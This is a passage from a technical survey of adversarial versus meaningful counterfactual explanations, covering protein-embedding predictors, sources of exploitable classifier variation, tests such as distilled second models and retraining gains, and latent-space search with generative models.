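| Enzyme activity | 0.36 | 16.5 | 1.6 | 0.051 |

The search could change each number by up to about 0.5, roughly ten times what even the enzyme predictor would need on this estimate, which helps explain why every prediction flipped. The search also kept the embedding with the highest confidence instead of the nearest one that flipped the prediction, so it probably went well past the decision boundary. Since all the results still decoded to their starting sequences, the decoding regions were probably large compared with the distances in the table.

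An experiment by Lu and colleagues is consistent with this. They decoded points along a straight line between the embeddings of two real proteins. In the original embedding space, the decoded sequence changed little along this line. After they rescaled the embeddings and compressed each row to 8 numbers, it changed more gradually. However, a predictor's gradient may point in a direction where the regions are narrower or wider than they are along this line.

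The estimates could be well off because real predictors are not weighted sums, and their gradients can grow or shrink during a search. Even recomputing the gradient at every step, as in *DeepFool*, does not guarantee the shortest route. A protein that started at a logit of −6 instead of −3 would need to move about 50% further. The movement may also be uneven, with a few important rows moving much further than average.

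The largest gap is that the size of the decoding regions is unreported, so nobody can check the distance condition. A simple way to measure it would be to start at a protein's embedding, move along the predictor's gradient, and record where the prediction flips and where an amino acid first changes. The code of Kłos and colleagues is public, so other researchers could do this for all three tasks.

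## Where the classifier's exploitable variations come from

Kłos and colleagues attribute their result to "high-frequency artifacts" in the predictor, but researchers use "high frequency" in two senses, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) distinguish in *Frequency Principle*. Image frequency is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next, so a blank wall has a low frequency and a fine texture has a high one. Response frequency is how quickly a predictor's output changes as its input changes. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) draws the same distinction.

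Many of the best-known experiments on adversarial images can't settle the claim about the protein predictor, because they concern image frequency and the claim is about response frequency.

### Fine detail and rapid response

A predictor can respond rapidly to a change that contains no fine detail. Let b be the average brightness of an image, from 0 to 1, and let the logit be

f = sin(200π · b)

Brightening every pixel by 0.005, about one brightness level out of 255, moves the sine by half a cycle, which reverses the sign of the logit and flips the prediction. Because every pixel changes by the same amount, the change has the lowest possible image frequency.

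Conversely, a predictor can respond only to the finest detail in an image and still have no high-frequency variation as its input changes. For example, if a chessboard is laid over a black-and-white photograph with one pixel per square, the logit could be the total brightness of the white squares minus that of the black ones. This logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so it varies linearly with the input.

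Response frequency applies to protein embeddings as easily as to images, but image frequency doesn't apply to embeddings because the 1,024 numbers in each row have no natural order and therefore no neighbours.

Xu and colleagues found that networks tend to learn slow variation before rapid variation. A network trained to reproduce sin(x) + sin(2x) first outputs roughly sin(x) and adds sin(2x) later. Networks trained on images of digits and everyday objects showed the same pattern. Xu and colleagues measured this only at the training images, so their result doesn't rule out high-frequency variation in directions in which the training data never vary.

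### Directions the training data never constrained

Dombrowski and colleagues argue that a classifier's gradients are noisy because it trains only on realistic data, which leaves its gradient "ill-specified" in directions that lead away from the data manifold.

In the loan example, suppose the form also asks for the number of boats, and every applicant in the training data entered 0. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, which is always 0 here, so the weight for boats keeps the random value it had before training. If that value is 0.3, the refused applicant with a logit of −1.5 can declare five boats and raise the logit to 0, the lowest score at which the bank lends.

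Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for a simple neural network:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x)

Each of the m hidden units is a ReLU, which computes a weighted sum of the d input numbers and outputs zero if the sum is negative. A unit is active when its sum is positive. The weights wᵢ start as random numbers with a typical size of 1/√d, and each uᵢ is randomly set to either 1/√m or −1/√m. Gradient descent trains only the wᵢ.

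The theorems assume that all the data lie in a flat subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. If the subspace has d − ℓ dimensions, there are ℓ independent directions at right angles to all the data.

Each training example changes wᵢ by a multiple of that example, so the updates stay in the subspace and the component of wᵢ orthogonal to it keeps its initial value. This component has no effect on inputs in the subspace, so it affects neither the training loss nor the test accuracy. It starts to affect the logit once a search leaves the subspace.

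Melamed and colleagues show that the leftover weights make the predictor steep. At an input in the subspace that activates k of the m units, the part of the gradient pointing out of the subspace has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the units are active and half the directions lie outside the data, the minimum is about 0.35, no matter how many numbers the input has. At that slope, changing the logit by 3 takes a movement of about 8.5. An input of 10,000 numbers, each of size 1, has a length of 100, so the movement is small by comparison.

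A steep gradient doesn't guarantee a flip, since the slope could level off. Melamed and colleagues prove that a flip exists under the stronger condition that ℓ is at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). The same direction out of the subspace then flips any input, forwards for one class and backwards for the other, and only the distance varies. Their upper limit on this distance is 64 times the logit if a quarter of the units are active and favour the other class, and half the directions lie outside the data. For a logit of 3 that is 192, which is longer than the entire input in the previous example. The limit is loose because the proof includes only the units that are certain to help, so the true distance may be much shorter.

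The logit can rise steadily along a direction outside the data, as it does with the number of boats, so the classifier's exploitable variations need not be high-frequency.

Smaller initial weights reduce the problem. If their typical size is β, the part of the gradient outside the subspace very likely has length at most β√(2kℓ/m). Reducing β from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) lowers this limit to 1/√d, and flipping a prediction then requires moving the input by about its own length.

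Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, has the same effect more gradually. Each training step multiplies the leftover weights by a factor slightly below 1. With 10,000 inputs and a factor of 0.999, the leftover weights reach the same limit after about 4,950 steps. With a factor of 0.99999, that many steps shrink them by only 5%.

Melamed and colleagues also tested smaller initial weights on a three-layer network with 784 inputs. They used two datasets, random points from a 28-dimensional sphere and handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions. The smaller the initial weights in the first layer, the larger the change an attack needed to flip a prediction. But the size of the initial weights made almost no difference for attacks that stayed within the data's subspace.

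Real data only roughly fit the assumption of a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, 216 directions account for 95% of the variation. The remaining directions hold the other 5%, so training still adjusts the weights there, but only weakly. Whether the theorems extend to curved manifolds is an open problem.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann et al., 2025) points out that a predictor can also have "spurious local variations" along the data manifold, among realistic inputs. A search that produces only realistic images can therefore still flip the prediction by exploiting one of these variations. Leftover weights in directions outside the data can't explain those cases.

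### Irregular gradients in deep networks

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how these jumps build up as networks get deeper. They used networks with a single number as input and 200 units per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients resembled white noise, so the gradient at one input gave almost no indication of the gradient at the next.

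They prove that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers, so it is 1/4 with two layers and about 1/1,000 with ten. Two inputs are typical if each activates half the units in every layer and a quarter of the units are active for both. Half the units active for one input are therefore also active for the other. A path through the network contributes to both gradients only if all its units are active for both inputs, so the fraction of paths they share halves with every layer.

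The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output. With the usual normalisation it falls roughly as 1/√L.

These irregular gradients are high-frequency variation that matters for a counterfactual search, because a gradient step relies on the slope staying similar for at least a short distance. In a network like the 24-layer one, the slope might change sooner than that. But the theorems describe networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to make the gradients more regular, and they leave open how the irregularity affects training.

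This is a weak explanation for the protein result, because the predictor has only two hidden layers. The theorem would give a correlation of 1/4 before training even for typical pairs of inputs. The embeddings along a short search are much closer together than typical pairs, so they probably activate mostly the same units and have similar gradients.

### Predictive but fragile features

A predictor can also be exploitable because it has learned a real correlation. Suppose applicants with pets did repay their loans more often. Using the number of pets would then make the bank's predictions more accurate, but an applicant could still change the number on the form without becoming more likely to repay.

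*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples come from features of this kind. The paper calls them non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that are highly predictive but brittle and incomprehensible to people.

In the main experiment, researchers altered images slightly so that a network misclassified them, then trained a new network on the altered images with the wrong labels. A picture that still looks like a dog to a person might be labeled a cat. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that networks trained only on such images classified new, unaltered images well. The small alterations must therefore have contained something that real cats have in common.

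*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of this training set. In one, only the fragile features could predict the new label. In the other, the visible content could predict it too, but pointed to a different class than the fragile features did. The networks learned the fragile features even in the second version.

Ilyas and colleagues also removed the fragile features from the training images. Networks trained on these images were less vulnerable to adversarial examples but less accurate on ordinary images, so some of the original accuracy had depended on those features.

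People may be able to perceive such features to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes a separate experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, their guesses were correct well above chance.

Fragile features explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data can learn the same fragile features, even if they have different designs. Weights left over from random initialization would not cause this, because they differ between networks that start from different random numbers.

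*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples don't use features of the data. It calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. The leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues studied fit this description. Both explanations can therefore be right about different adversarial examples, and a flipped prediction doesn't show which one applies.

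### Experiments on fine detail in images

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split each CIFAR-10 image into a low-frequency part that looks almost identical to the original and a high-frequency part containing fine detail that people can barely make out. They present eight test images for which a network classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but misclassified the low-frequency part. They selected these examples, so the images show that a network can rely on fine detail, but not how often it does.

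They then trained networks on one part alone and tested them on complete images. With the same split, networks trained on the low-frequency part reached 75% accuracy, while those trained on fine detail reached 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

That doesn't make fine detail useless for prediction, because the complete test images also contained coarse content that was absent from the training images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) removed the coarse content from both the training and test images of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Accuracy still exceeded 50%, even though people could hardly see what remained in the images. Yin and colleagues suggest that this detail is related to the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues.

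Fine detail is probably not the main cause of adversarial examples, because making a network less sensitive to it helps only a little. When Wang and colleagues blurred the filters in a network's first layer, accuracy under a strong attack rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86% to 63%. A network trained on adversarial examples did better than the blurred one, with 40% under the same attack and 71% on unaltered images.

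Yin and colleagues tested sensitivity to each image frequency by adding a faint wave pattern of that frequency to the images and counting the errors. A network with ordinary training was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarial changes they generated for such a network were spread evenly across frequencies, so they contained a larger share of fine detail than natural images, which consist mostly of low frequencies. They conclude that removing fine detail, for instance with JPEG compression, should not be expected to protect a network, because an attacker can easily find errors at lower frequencies.

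In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue that adversarial changes are not inherently high-frequency. They measured how strongly each of 64 image frequencies affected a network's highest score during an attack. High frequencies mattered most on CIFAR-10, but low and middle frequencies mattered most on ImageNet and a smaller version of it. The pattern held when they changed the type of network, shrank the larger images, or limited the attack's size differently.

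They also trained networks after deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on ImageNet. This helps explain the disagreement, since much of the earlier evidence for high frequencies came from CIFAR-10, where networks can do without most of the lowest frequencies.

The frequencies probably depend on more than the dataset, which is the only factor in Maiya and colleagues' conclusion. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that they also depend on which frequencies the model is biased towards. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) likewise found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to vary with its dataset, training method and architecture.

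These experiments all measured which visual patterns change a network's output, but not how abruptly the output changes as the input changes. They therefore neither support nor contradict the idea that the protein predictor has high-frequency variation.

### The likeliest source in the protein predictor

The protein predictor is a small network with a very large input, about 243,000 numbers for an average fluorescent protein. Kłos and colleagues train it on 80% of each dataset, which gives fewer training proteins than input numbers in all three tasks. A set of 1,000 embeddings can span at most 1,000 independent directions, however many numbers each embedding contains. The table shows how many directions the training data must therefore leave uncovered.

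| Task | Numbers in an average embedding | Training proteins | Uncovered directions, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescence | 242,600 | 43,200 | 199,400 (82%) |
| Enzyme activity | 104,400 | 48,600 | 55,900 (54%) |
| Stability | 46,100 | 36,700 | 9,400 (20%) |

The true numbers are probably higher. The fluorescence proteins, for example, are all related, so their embeddings are likely to differ in far fewer than 43,200 directions.

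Unconstrained directions therefore seem to be the best explanation for the protein result, but nobody seems to have tested this on these predictors, and the theorems of Melamed and colleagues don't strictly apply. The protein predictor has three layers of weights instead of two, and Kłos and colleagues trained it with Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately and so can move the weights out of the subspace that the data span. Even a two-layer network with 512 hidden units would need about 407,000 directions outside that subspace for the theorems to guarantee a flip, which is more than there are numbers in an average fluorescence embedding.

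The measured gradients suggest that leftover initial weights are only part of the explanation. In the two-layer network, with half the units active, these weights would contribute a gradient of length at most about 1. For fluorescence and stability, the average gradient was longer than 1, so training probably produced much of the slope. For enzyme activity, it was much shorter than 1, and leftover weights alone could account for it.

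The slope that training added could come from fragile features or from coincidences in the training data. A network with more inputs than training examples can easily fit patterns that hold only by chance. Kłos and colleagues suspect that the enzyme predictor had overfitted to noisy labels.

Leftover weights could still have been enough to flip the predictions. For fluorescence, the theorem's minimum gradient outside the data would be about 0.45 if half the units were active. At that slope, raising the logit from −3 to 2.944 would require moving each number in the embedding by about 0.027, and the search could move each one by up to about 0.5.

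## Tests that separate adversarial from meaningful counterfactuals

The flip rate, the share of attempts in which the prediction changes to the target, can't distinguish adversarial from meaningful counterfactuals on its own. The search optimises for a changed prediction, so it can reach 100% by exploiting quirks of the predictor, as the gradient search in the protein study did, or by finding meaningful changes. A useful test has to check something the search did not optimise.

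### Closeness and image quality

Papers on image counterfactuals usually also report how close each result is to the original and how realistic it looks. These scores don't help tell adversarial counterfactuals from meaningful ones, because an unchanged image gets a perfect score on both. Its distance from the original is zero. The most common realism score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the average and spread of the features a network computes for the originals and for the counterfactuals. Lower is better, and identical sets score zero.

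In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) compared the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues with a method that uses a generative model. On handwritten digits, the gradient search's counterfactuals were an average distance of 16 from the originals, against 99 for the generative method's. They also had a better FID, 50 against 91, even though people can recognise the target digit more easily in the generative method's images.

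On face photographs, FID favoured the generative method, with 98 against 206. But two other realism scores, which measure how well networks trained to reconstruct real images can reconstruct a counterfactual, were almost the same for both methods. In one example, an almost black image scored better than a legible figure eight, presumably because it contained so little to reconstruct.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) argue in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* that FID is biased because a counterfactual leaves most pixels untouched. They split the images into two halves and compare the counterfactuals from one half with the originals in the other, so that no counterfactual is compared with its own original. This removes the bias they describe, but a set of unchanged images would still score well because they are real photographs.

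They also score the similarity of faces using the features that a face-recognition network computes. Identical images score 1, and higher is better. On the smile task, the unfinished images from their own method, ACE, which can contain unrealistic artefacts, scored 0.92, while the finished ones scored 0.89.

### Decoding the result and encoding it again

For a search on embeddings, the simplest test is to decode the result and compare it with the original. This takes little compute, and a match proves that the counterfactual is adversarial, because the decoded input has not changed. Kłos and colleagues calculate their adversarial rate this way. Their own method also makes this comparison, and it stops early only if the prediction has flipped and the decoded sequence differs from the original.

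Comparing the decoded counterfactual with the original input is less informative when the search itself requires them to differ, because a single irrelevant mutation is enough to pass. The comparison is also no use after a search on pixels, where every change that flips the prediction also changes the picture.

Encoding the decoded sequence again and repeating the prediction is a stricter test, because the flip can disappear even when the decoded sequence contains a mutation. The test still misses mutations that flip the prediction only because of a quirk in the predictor.

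Kłos and colleagues apply this check unevenly. The two baselines that mutate sequences pass it automatically because they encode every candidate, but the new method skips the encoder and counts flips at the optimised embedding. Some of those flips might disappear after encoding the mutated sequences, so the success rates are not strictly comparable.

### Filtering the result

For images, a diffusion model can serve as a filter. The test adds noise to the counterfactual, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and runs the predictor on the cleaned image. If the original prediction returns, the change in prediction probably depended on a faint pattern that the filter erased.

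ACE already applies a filter of this kind during its search, but with fewer steps. When Jeanneret and colleagues cleaned the unfinished images with this shortened filter, 99.97% had the target prediction for smiling, compared with 93.4% when they used all the diffusion model's steps. For age, the figure fell from 99.8% to 93.5%. They had expected these drops because the search had optimised the images for the shortened filter. A filter used in the search is therefore too easy a test.

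The filter can also raise false alarms, since it may erase a small but meaningful change. It can alter features unrelated to the prediction. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that it sometimes changed a person's hairstyle when the target was a smile. With too much noise, the filter alone could change the class. A fair test would therefore also run the filter on the original image and check that the prediction stays the same.

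The filter's main weakness is that it removes only unrealistic patterns, and a predictor can also have quirks on realistic images. ACE's counterfactuals come out of a diffusion model, yet many still fail when a second model classifies them.

### Asking a second model

If a flip depends on weights left over from one network's random start, it probably won't carry over to a network with a different start. Bender and colleagues use this to test counterfactuals. They distil a second model from the predictor, meaning that they train a new network to reproduce the predictor's outputs, and they start it from different random weights. The non-adversarial rate is then

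NA = (counterfactuals that flip both models) / (counterfactuals that flip the predictor)

Distillation matters because the second model should share the correlations the predictor has learned, including spurious ones. Suppose a predictor recognises smiles by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and a counterfactual changes only the tag. A model trained on photographs without this correlation would probably not change its prediction, and the test would reject a counterfactual that correctly shows what the predictor relies on. A distilled model would probably have learned to use the tag too.

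Bender and colleagues compared ACE with two related methods, DiME and FastDiME, and with their own, SCE. All four use a diffusion model to keep the images realistic, and SCE also searches with a smoothed copy of the predictor. The predictors were ResNet-18 networks, a common type of image classifier, and each had learned from data with a misleading correlation:

- The tagged faces are photographs from the CelebA collection with an added copyright tag that correlates with smiling.
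- The Camelyon17 images show tissue with or without cancer, and the cancerous samples come from a different hospital than the benign ones.
- The Square images are artificial. Each shows a square whose brightness determines the class, on a background whose brightness correlates with it.

The last column of the table is the product of the two rates, which gives the share of all attempts that flipped both models.

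| Data | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Flipped both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged faces | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19.0% |
| | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11.0% |
| | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.5% |
| | SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Camelyon17 | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 16.5% |
| | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 41.5% |
| | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 46.5% |
| | SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 53.0% |
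| Square | ACE | 3.4% | 100% | 3.4% |
| | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| | FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 8.8% |
| | SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

On the tagged faces, seven out of eight of DiME's flips did not carry over to the second model, although its flip rate was almost as high as SCE's. On Camelyon17, DiME's flip rate was far higher than SCE's.

The non-adversarial rate also has a limitation, because it ignores failed attempts. ACE scores 100% on the Square data even though it flipped only 3.4% of the predictions. On Camelyon17, SCE leads FastDiME by 40 percentage points on the non-adversarial rate, but by only 6.5 points when failed attempts are included.

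Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, add a measure that avoids this problem, the share of all attempts that flip the second model. On Camelyon17, this share was 50.5% for SCE and 44.0% for DiME, a much smaller gap than between their non-adversarial rates (95.3% and 47.8%). When they reimplemented the older methods, FastDiME's non-adversarial rate on Camelyon17 was 36% instead of 60%. Differences of 10 or 20 points between methods may therefore not mean much.

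### When the second model is wrong

A meaningful counterfactual can fail this test if it only just crosses the decision boundary. In the loan example, the search stopped at an income of about £40,600 and 1.8 pets, with a logit of about 0.15. Suppose a second model gives income and pets the same weights but subtracts 5.5 instead of 5.25. Its logit would be about −0.1, so it would refuse the loan even though the models differ only in that constant. Searches that stop as soon as the prediction flips are the most likely to produce counterfactuals that fail in this way.

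The opposite error, passing an adversarial change, is more worrying. It can happen because some adversarial changes transfer between models, particularly when both have learned the same fragile features from the data. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their "oracle score", an earlier test that checks whether a separately trained classifier agrees with the predictor about the counterfactual. On face photographs, the classifier agreed with 83% of the label changes produced by plain gradient search and 90% of those produced by the generative method. The gap would be much wider if the score cleanly separated adversarial from meaningful changes.

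The result also depends on which second model is used. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same digit counterfactuals twice, rescaling the pixel values and training new classifiers for the second round. Agreement fell from 73% to 48% for the gradient search, but only from 93% to 92% for the generative method. Using several second models would make the test more reliable, and a large spread in their results would be a warning sign.

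For data with several labels per image, Hvilshøj and colleagues propose the Label Variation Score. It uses a separate classifier for each label and measures how much each classifier's output differs between the original and the counterfactual. If a counterfactual adds makeup to a face, the output for lipstick should change and the output for smiling should not. One method they tested, a gradient search guided by an autoencoder, had less effect on all the labels, which suggests that its changes were specific to the predictor. The score doesn't measure changes in unlabelled attributes.

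The test may also favor SCE, because it uses a distilled model to check changes that SCE found with another distilled model. The two start from different random weights, but a change that works on one may be more likely to work on the other. The two models are more alike in the study by Zeid and Bender, who train the second model in much the same way as the smoothed model that guides their search.

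One of their experiments suggests that this explains only part of SCE's advantage. On a hair-colour task, following the original predictor's gradients gave a non-adversarial rate of 44.4%, while following the smoothed model's gradients gave 86.7%. SmoothGrad, which averages the original predictor's gradients over noisy copies of the image, reached 80.0% without using a distilled model in the search. Searching with a distilled model also doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual will pass the test. When Bender and colleagues repeated the tagged-face test with a vision transformer, a different type of network, SCE's rate fell to 63.9%, not far above ACE's 54.6%.

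### Comparing features in a robust model

A robust model is a network that has learned to resist adversarial changes, usually by training on them. One can run the original and the counterfactual through it and measure the distance between their features, instead of using its prediction. Jeanneret and colleagues note that attacks on robust classifiers produce meaningful changes in the image, unlike the noise that fools ordinary ones. If the distance is large, the visible content has probably changed too, whereas the distance should be small for an adversarial counterfactual.

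The calculation resembles the face similarity score, but here near-identical features count against the counterfactual. There is no natural threshold for how far the features should move. The feature distance between real images of the two classes would give at least a rough scale.

The test can also reject faithful explanations, because the predictor may depend on predictive but fragile patterns that a robust model doesn't use. If a cancer classifier relies on a faint difference in staining between hospitals, a counterfactual that changes only the stain is faithful, but the robust model's features might hardly change.

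### Retraining the predictor

The most demanding test is to use the counterfactuals to repair the predictor. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. A teacher, who can be a person or a model with access to better data, compares each counterfactual with its original and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it hasn't, the counterfactual joins the training data with the original image's label. After retraining, the predictor should rely less on whatever the counterfactual changed.

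Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give an example of a "false" counterfactual in which a classifier changes its prediction to "smiling" because the watermark has become more opaque, while the person's mouth stays the same. They treat adversarial examples separately, as barely visible changes that reveal nothing about the concepts a model uses. The watermark counterfactual, by contrast, reveals that the classifier depends on the watermark.

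The gain is the share of the predictor's errors that retraining removes, measured on data without the misleading correlation:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error rate before

A rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% counts as a 50% gain because it closes half the gap to 100%. The table shows the gains that Bender and colleagues report next to gains calculated from the accuracies in the study by Bender, Delzer and colleagues. The latter study tested the same four methods with 1,000 images per dataset.

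| Data | Method | Gain, Bender and colleagues | Gain, Bender, Delzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged faces | ACE | 37.8% | 57.6% |
| | DiME | 3.0% | 22.0% |
| | FastDiME | 8.3% | 18.9% |
| | SCE | 69.6% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | ACE | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| | DiME | −3.8% | −15.4% |
| | FastDiME | 16.3% | −10.1% |
| | SCE | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| Square | ACE | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | DiME | 9.3% | 0.0% |
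| | FastDiME | −3.3% | 75.7% |
| | SCE | 93.4% | 88.8% |

SCE ranks first every time, and measuring the gain doesn't involve a distilled model, so the gain is better evidence for SCE than the non-adversarial rate is. The other methods' results vary between studies. FastDiME made the Square predictor slightly worse in one study but removed three quarters of its errors in another, and ACE went from well behind SCE on the tagged faces to level with it. Differences in the studies' training data and in how they average accuracy may explain some of this variation.

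To check that the improvement didn't come just from having more images, Bender, Delzer and colleagues also used a teacher that accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random. With this teacher, the predictor did no better than guessing. The teacher's knowledge is therefore essential, so the test only works where someone already knows which feature should matter.

A low gain can also have several causes. The method's counterfactuals may be adversarial, there may be too few of them, or they may all change the same feature. ACE's gain of zero on the Square data is hard to interpret because ACE flipped only 3.4% of the predictions.

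A high gain doesn't rule out adversarial counterfactuals either. Zeid and Bender tested five methods on faces where blond hair correlated with being female. DiME had the lowest non-adversarial rate, 19.5%, and the highest gain, 21.7%. SCE had a non-adversarial rate of 98.9% and a gain of 15.0%. One possible reason is that an adversarial counterfactual still shows the original class, so the teacher adds it to the training data with the original label. This is effectively adversarial training, which could improve the predictor even if the images explain nothing.

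### People and real photographs

People have played only a small part in these tests. Bender, Delzer and colleagues had a human teacher look at pairs of Square images and accept or reject each counterfactual. Retraining on these decisions improved the predictor, though less than retraining on decisions from a model with access to better data. This shows that human feedback can help repair a predictor, but the test didn't measure how often people can tell an adversarial counterfactual from a meaningful one, or whether they understand the predictor better afterwards. Hvilshøj and colleagues mention several papers with human studies of counterfactual methods but leave them out of their comparison because such studies are usually specific to one domain.

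Jeanneret and colleagues ran a more direct test. Many of their counterfactuals for a classifier of young and old faces added a frown, so they photographed a person with and without a frown in the same scene. The frown changed the prediction from young to old. They also found that high cheekbones could make the classifier label an unsmiling person as smiling, and that red makeup on the cheeks raised its confidence. Nobody had optimised the pixels in these photographs, so hidden noise from a search can't explain the results. But there are only a few examples, and the method works only for changes that a person can describe and act out.

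For proteins, the equivalent test is to find or make the mutated protein and measure it. Kłos and colleagues made no new proteins, but some of their method's counterfactuals matched sequences already in the datasets whose measurements put them in the target class. There were 16 such matches for fluorescence, 18 for enzyme activity and 4 for stability, out of more than 2,000 test proteins for each task.

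## Searching in the latent space of a generative model

Letting a search change an image only through a generative model is one way to keep it from exploiting noise. The search adjusts z, a generator g turns z into an image g(z), and the predictor classifies that image. Because the predictor receives g(z), rather than z as in the protein study, a z that flips the prediction can't decode back to the original. The generator may also keep out invisible noise, since it was trained on faces or digits and not on static.

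### REVISE

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, developed a search of this kind for people whom a bank has refused credit. They wanted the smallest change that would get an applicant approved, provided that the changed record is one a real applicant might have:

minimise c(x₀, x) such that f(x) = approve and p(x) > γ

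Here x₀ is the applicant's record, c is a distance, p(x) is how probable the record x is among real applicants, and γ is the lowest acceptable probability.

Nobody knows p(x) exactly, so they replace it with a generative model, usually a variational autoencoder (VAE). This is an encoder and decoder trained so that the embeddings of real data roughly fill a bell-shaped distribution, and decoding a typical point of that distribution should give a plausible record. Their algorithm, REVISE, encodes the applicant's record and then takes gradient steps on z to minimise

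ℓ(f(g(z)), approve) + λ · c(x₀, g(z))

until the decision changes. This is the usual counterfactual objective with g(z) in place of x′. The condition p(x) > γ has disappeared, so the realism of the result now depends entirely on the generator.

The generator doesn't always provide it. In one of their examples, a neural network predicts that a credit-card client will default. Some of the changes REVISE produces are sensible, such as cutting the months overdue from 12 to 0.4. But it also sets the client's highest bill of the past six months to 1,549 and the most recent bill to 2,060, although the highest bill can't be lower than the most recent one. Joshi and colleagues point out the contradiction and suggest that searching on the record directly, with explicit constraints, could avoid it. An earlier method without a generative model did no better for the same client. With a linear predictor,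 its changes included raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and changing the client's marital status.

### How a generator damps noise

Dombrowski and colleagues apply the same search to images but drop the distance term. They also explain mathematically why the generator should keep the search away from noise.

Let J be the generator's Jacobian, a table of how fast each pixel changes as each number in z changes. If ∇f is the gradient with respect to the pixels, the gradient with respect to z is Jᵀ∇f, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. A step of size η along this gradient changes the image to approximately

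g(z + η · Jᵀ∇f) ≈ g(z) + η · J Jᵀ∇f

A gradient step on pixels changes the image by η · ∇f. The same step in latent space changes it by approximately η · J Jᵀ∇f, where J is the generator's Jacobian. Multiplying by J Jᵀ shrinks the step in any image direction that barely changes when the latent code moves.

Suppose an image is described by two numbers, hair colour and noise. The generator changes hair colour easily but barely changes the noise, so J is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01. The predictor is ten times as sensitive to noise as to hair colour, with a gradient of (1, 10). A search on the image itself would therefore change the noise ten times as much as the hair colour. A search on z first multiplies the gradient by Jᵀ, giving (1, 0.1), and the generator then multiplies this step by J, giving (1, 0.001), so the hair colour changes a thousand times as much as the noise.

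The noise shrinks once when the gradient passes back through the generator and again when the step passes forward. This holds for plain gradient steps, but Dombrowski and colleagues used Adam in their image experiments. Adam rescales each gradient entry, so its first step in the example would move z equally in both directions. The image would then move by amounts in the ratio 1 to 0.01, so the noise would shrink only once.

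Damping also can't help if the predictor responds only to the noise. If hair colour had no effect on the prediction, the gradient would be (0, 10), and the search would slowly add noise. Changing the noise by 0.3 would require moving z by 30. Numbers in z usually lie between −3 and 3, so this would take the generator far outside the range it was trained on. A search with no penalty on unusual values of z can go there if it takes enough steps.

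### The assumptions behind the theorems

Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the damping becomes complete under certain conditions. Their main theorem concerns normalising flows, which are invertible generative networks with as many latent numbers as the image has pixel values. It assumes that the data lie in a layer of thickness δ around a manifold with fewer dimensions than the image space, and that the flow has learned the data distribution well, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) below some ε less than 1. Under these assumptions, the part of J Jᵀ that leads out of the layer goes to zero as δ does.

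This is because an accurate flow has to place more than 1 − ε of its probability inside the layer. Most values of a latent number fall between −2 and 2, a range of width 4. If the layer is 0.04 thick, the flow has to compress that range about a hundredfold, which gives the entry of 0.01 in the example.

A second theorem covers autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose generators are trained to produce data that a second network misclassifies as real. These models can't represent every possible image, so the theorem needs the stronger assumption that the generator can produce all of the data manifold. It also assumes that wherever the generator can leave the manifold, its outputs extend beyond the data layer.

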